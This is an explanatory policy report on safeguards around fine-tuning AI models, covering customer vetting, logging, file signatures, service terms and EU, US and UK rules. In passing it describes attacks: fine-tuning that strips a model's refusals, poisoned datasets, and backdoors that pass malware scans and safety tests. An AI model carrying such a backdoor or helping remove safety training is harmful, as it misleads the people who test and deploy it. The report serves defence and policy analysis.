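Banks must verify their customers' identities, and AI companies can do the same before accepting a fine-tuning job. Casper and colleagues include these "know your customer" checks among the tools that developers of hosted models have and developers of open-weight models generally lack. The checks make it harder for someone whose account the provider has closed to return under another name. They don't examine the data, so a verified customer can still unknowingly upload a poisoned dataset.

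Vetting can also make screening more accurate, because a flagged job is more likely to be malicious if it comes from a group of customers who submit malicious jobs more often. If new and unverified customers are such a group, the provider could audit them more thoroughly, or limit them to smaller jobs and weaker models, and leave established customers alone. Nobody outside the companies knows whether customers' records predict misuse well enough for this to work, and an attacker could take over an established account.

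Providers can also check the identity of people who download a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow user verification for models released under an open-source licence, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But the licence must let people redistribute the model, so a verified user can pass it on to someone who hasn't been checked.

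### Withholding weights, limiting outputs and keeping logs

A developer who is unsure about a model can release it in stages. Casper and colleagues describe giving people partial access first, watching for unexpected uses, and changing the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. Withholding the weights limits research, however. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on how models represent information requires direct access to the weights, and that open models let people keep sensitive data on their own premises.

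Limiting what the interface returns blocks some attacks. The 2018 method for identifying a classifier's starting model used the product's raw scores, so it would fail against a product that returned only a label. In *Beyond Owls*, models picked up hidden traits from another model's probabilities for each possible next token, which a provider can also withhold. These limits don't stop attackers who want the text itself. Zhang and colleagues recovered customers' private messages through an ordinary chat interface. Withholding probabilities also makes it harder for honest developers to judge how confident a model is.

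To trace a harmful model, an investigator needs logs of who started the job, which version of the starting model and which settings it used, and how the finished model did in tests. The investigator also needs to know which data the provider trained on, but customers want their data kept confidential. One compromise is to delete the data but keep its hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If the customer later hands over a dataset, the provider can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same one. If several people share an access key, the log identifies the account but not the person who used it.

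### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service in three steps, which OpenAI lists on its page of upcoming shutdowns:

- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
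- **2 July 2026:** the company also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- **6 January 2027:** the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Many customers will lose theirs on 14 January 2027, when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both shut down, eight days after the last date for new fine-tuning jobs.

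OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes its reasons, which do not include security: newer models follow instructions and formats much better, prompting has become cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require fine-tuning.

The withdrawal may still affect security. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (January 2024) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Ending such a service should widen the gap again, because an attacker can no longer open a new account and use OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals.

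The benefit of closing a hosted service depends on what attackers can use instead. Open-weight models with their refusals removed are easy to find, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Closing the service therefore makes little difference for tasks that an open model can already do, but it removes one route to tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, until open models catch up.

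Some honest customers will move to open-weight models, where they lose the provider's screening, safety tests and monitoring. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data may then weaken a model's refusals without any check to catch it. Other customers will stop fine-tuning. In Sawers's article, Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, says that a few specialised firms are training models more than ever, while most developers now work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Prompting leaves the weights and their safety training unchanged, so each customer who switches to it improves safety. It is too early to know how many customers will make each choice.

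### Terms at other services

Customers who still want a company to run the training have alternatives. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

| Service | Who can start a job | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers who recently used a fine-tuned model, until 6 January 2027 | The fine-tuned model stops when its base model does |
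| Microsoft Foundry | People whose organisation has given them a training role | Deployment needs a separate permission |
| Google Vertex AI | Business customers | Google manages the service |
| Amazon Bedrock | Business customers | Amazon manages the service |
| Tinker | Customers who accept Thinking Machines' terms | The rules also cover modified weights and downstream users |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is unusual because it covers both people who train through the company's Tinker service and people who download its open weights. It also applies to any modified version of the weights. The policy bans uses such as weapons development, malicious code, fraud and sexual material involving children. Customers who build products on a model are responsible for their own users' compliance and must tell those users about any known material limitations or risks.

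The policy also forbids people to "circumvent, disable, or remove" a model's safety measures. The sentence then mentions conduct and content that the policy prohibits, so it is unclear whether the ban covers every removal or only removal for a prohibited purpose. Under the narrower reading, researchers could remove refusals in order to study them. The policy does not require anyone to test a model again after fine-tuning.

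Thinking Machines can enforce these rules on Tinker by closing an account. If someone has downloaded the weights, the company would have to learn of the violation and then rely on the courts.

### Checking a downloaded file

Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, so a downloaded model can do damage before anyone uses it. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has an older file format that uses pickle, Python's built-in method of saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or take control of the machine. An adapter saved this way is as dangerous as a full model, even if it adds few weights.

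Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes the risk of code running from the weights file. It stores only a description of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The rest of the download needs to be checked separately, since some models come with Python programs that the user's software will run if the user allows it.

Malware scanners look for commands that a model file does not need, such as one that opens a connection to an outside computer. They can miss disguised code, and they cannot find a backdoor in learned weights because it consists of ordinary numbers.

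A cryptographic signature shows whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. The publisher computes the file's hash, then signs it with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. A hash alone is weaker protection when it is on the same website as the file, because an intruder could replace both.

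In November 2026, an intruder at Prime Intellect replaced a hosted DeepSeek model with an edited copy. Comparing the hash of the running weights with that of the original would have revealed the swap, provided the intruder could not also tamper with the comparison. A signature check has to specify the expected publisher, because the edited copy was already public and whoever made it could have given it a valid signature.

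### Why a signature does not show that a model is safe

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file, but it does not prove that the model is safe. A dishonest publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, and an honest one can sign a fine-tuned model without knowing that someone tampered with the starting model or that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the fine-tuned model's refusals.

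Fine-tuning also breaks the chain of provenance, because the new weights have a new hash that the original signature doesn't cover. Whoever fine-tuned the model has to sign the new weights and record their origin. A useful record lists the starting model, the datasets, the adapters and each round of training. Microsoft's service puts part of this in the fine-tuned model's name, which includes the base model and a job identifier.

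Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. This gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is responsible for it. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products, whose developers have to choose to install a fix. With good records, those developers could at least find out that they are affected. But the records' reliability depends on the people who write them, and if a publisher merges an adapter into a model without mentioning it, the merge leaves no visible trace.

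| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safer file format | The weights file cannot run code when opened | Other code in the download; harmful behaviour |
| Malware scan | The file contains known dangerous commands | Disguised code; harmful behaviour |
| Signature | Who signed the file, and that it has not changed since | Anything wrong before signing |
| Record of origin | Which models and data the publisher lists | False or missing entries |
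| Safety test | How the model behaves on the inputs tried | Triggers that nobody tried |

An adapter does nothing until someone attaches it to a model, and valid signatures on both files do not show how the adapter and model behave together. Whoever combines them also has to test the combination.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider under EU law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. These include writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

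The Act does not specify when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A rough formula shows how high this is. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about

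$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when training works out the corrections. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a million tokens therefore takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{6} = 4.2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. If the original training took $10^{25}$, the threshold is $10^{25}/3$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. That is roughly eight million times as much as the fine-tuning job. To reach it, a customer would have to train the model on nearly 8 trillion tokens.

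If whoever modifies the model does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. The example falls far below the lower figure too. An earlier draft set a stricter, fixed limit of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The same model would have reached that limit after about 8 billion tokens.

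The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

The one-third compute threshold is a reasonable basis for documentation duties but a poor measure of danger, because the amount of computation has little to do with how much safety training a model loses, as the attacks with ten examples showed. The guidelines leave some room for this, since the underlying test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly and the threshold is only an indication. The FAQ is less flexible and ties provider status to the one-third figure. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can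 settle the meaning of the Act.

For most models, a modifier who crosses the threshold must provide only documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, all limited to the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model counts as posing it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By the same logic, original providers should be able to foresee the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, and so should account for them in their risk assessments.

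Hosted fine-tuning also makes it unclear who modified the model, because the customer supplies the data but the service runs the training. The Commission decides case by case and treats control over the weights as an important factor, which may mean that the service counts as the modifier. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests ways for providers and their licensees to divide the responsibility by contract.

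### Other duties in the EU

Someone who stays below the threshold can still have duties because of what the finished product does. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model to rank job applicants and sells the result. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats such a tool as high-risk when its scores are the main basis for a decision. The company would then have obligations as the provider of a high-risk system, however little computation it had used.

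A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Further fine-tuning could be such a change, which gives companies a reason to keep a record of every version.

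The amendment also bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits putting a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such output. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This is the EU rule that applies most directly to fine-tuned image generators, because it depends on what a system can produce, regardless of how it was trained.

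The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It intends to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

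### Guidance in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion. NIST's taxonomy of attacks lists the removal of refusals through fine-tuning as a threat but imposes no duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model of this kind. An ordinary customer's fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold.

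The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. They should also publish hashes so that others can check the files, and organisations should rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The code addresses fine-tuning more directly than a computing threshold does, but it does not specify which updates are major.

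In a 2024 brief, Stanford HAI advised policymakers to focus on model use, information sharing and risk reduction more than on whether a model is open or closed. This is sound advice for fine-tuning, since the same harmless dataset can weaken either kind of model.

### Should every fine-tuned model be tested again?

The simplest rule would require a new safety test after every round of fine-tuning, because earlier results don't apply to the changed weights. The test would be most useful for catching accidental damage, but a model with a hidden backdoor could still pass.

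Cost should not stop most companies from auditing fine-tuning jobs. Even the ten-agent audit that Egler and colleagues tried would cost only a little over $10 per job. Dealing with jobs that fail the audit would cost more, because someone has to decide whether a model that answers questions about malware is dangerous or belongs to a security firm that needs those answers. A small company may have no one qualified to judge.

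The objection is stronger for researchers. The TamperBench study ran 7,560 trials, so auditing each at that price would have added more than $75,000. Many safety researchers also produce harmful models on purpose, and a rule blocking every model that failed the audit would stop the work that revealed these problems.

Requiring the test before deployment instead of after training would avoid most of this. Researchers could train what they liked in a closed setting, and a company would test only the versions it meant to release. Microsoft's permissions already separate training from deployment, and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

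The test would have to cover the exact file that is deployed, because even repeating the same training run can produce a less safe model. A signed record containing the test results and the file's hash would let a customer or regulator confirm that the results belong to that file. A provider could enforce this on its own service by refusing to run a model without such a record. Nobody can enforce it on someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home, and a regulator could act against that person only after they had offered the resulting model to others.
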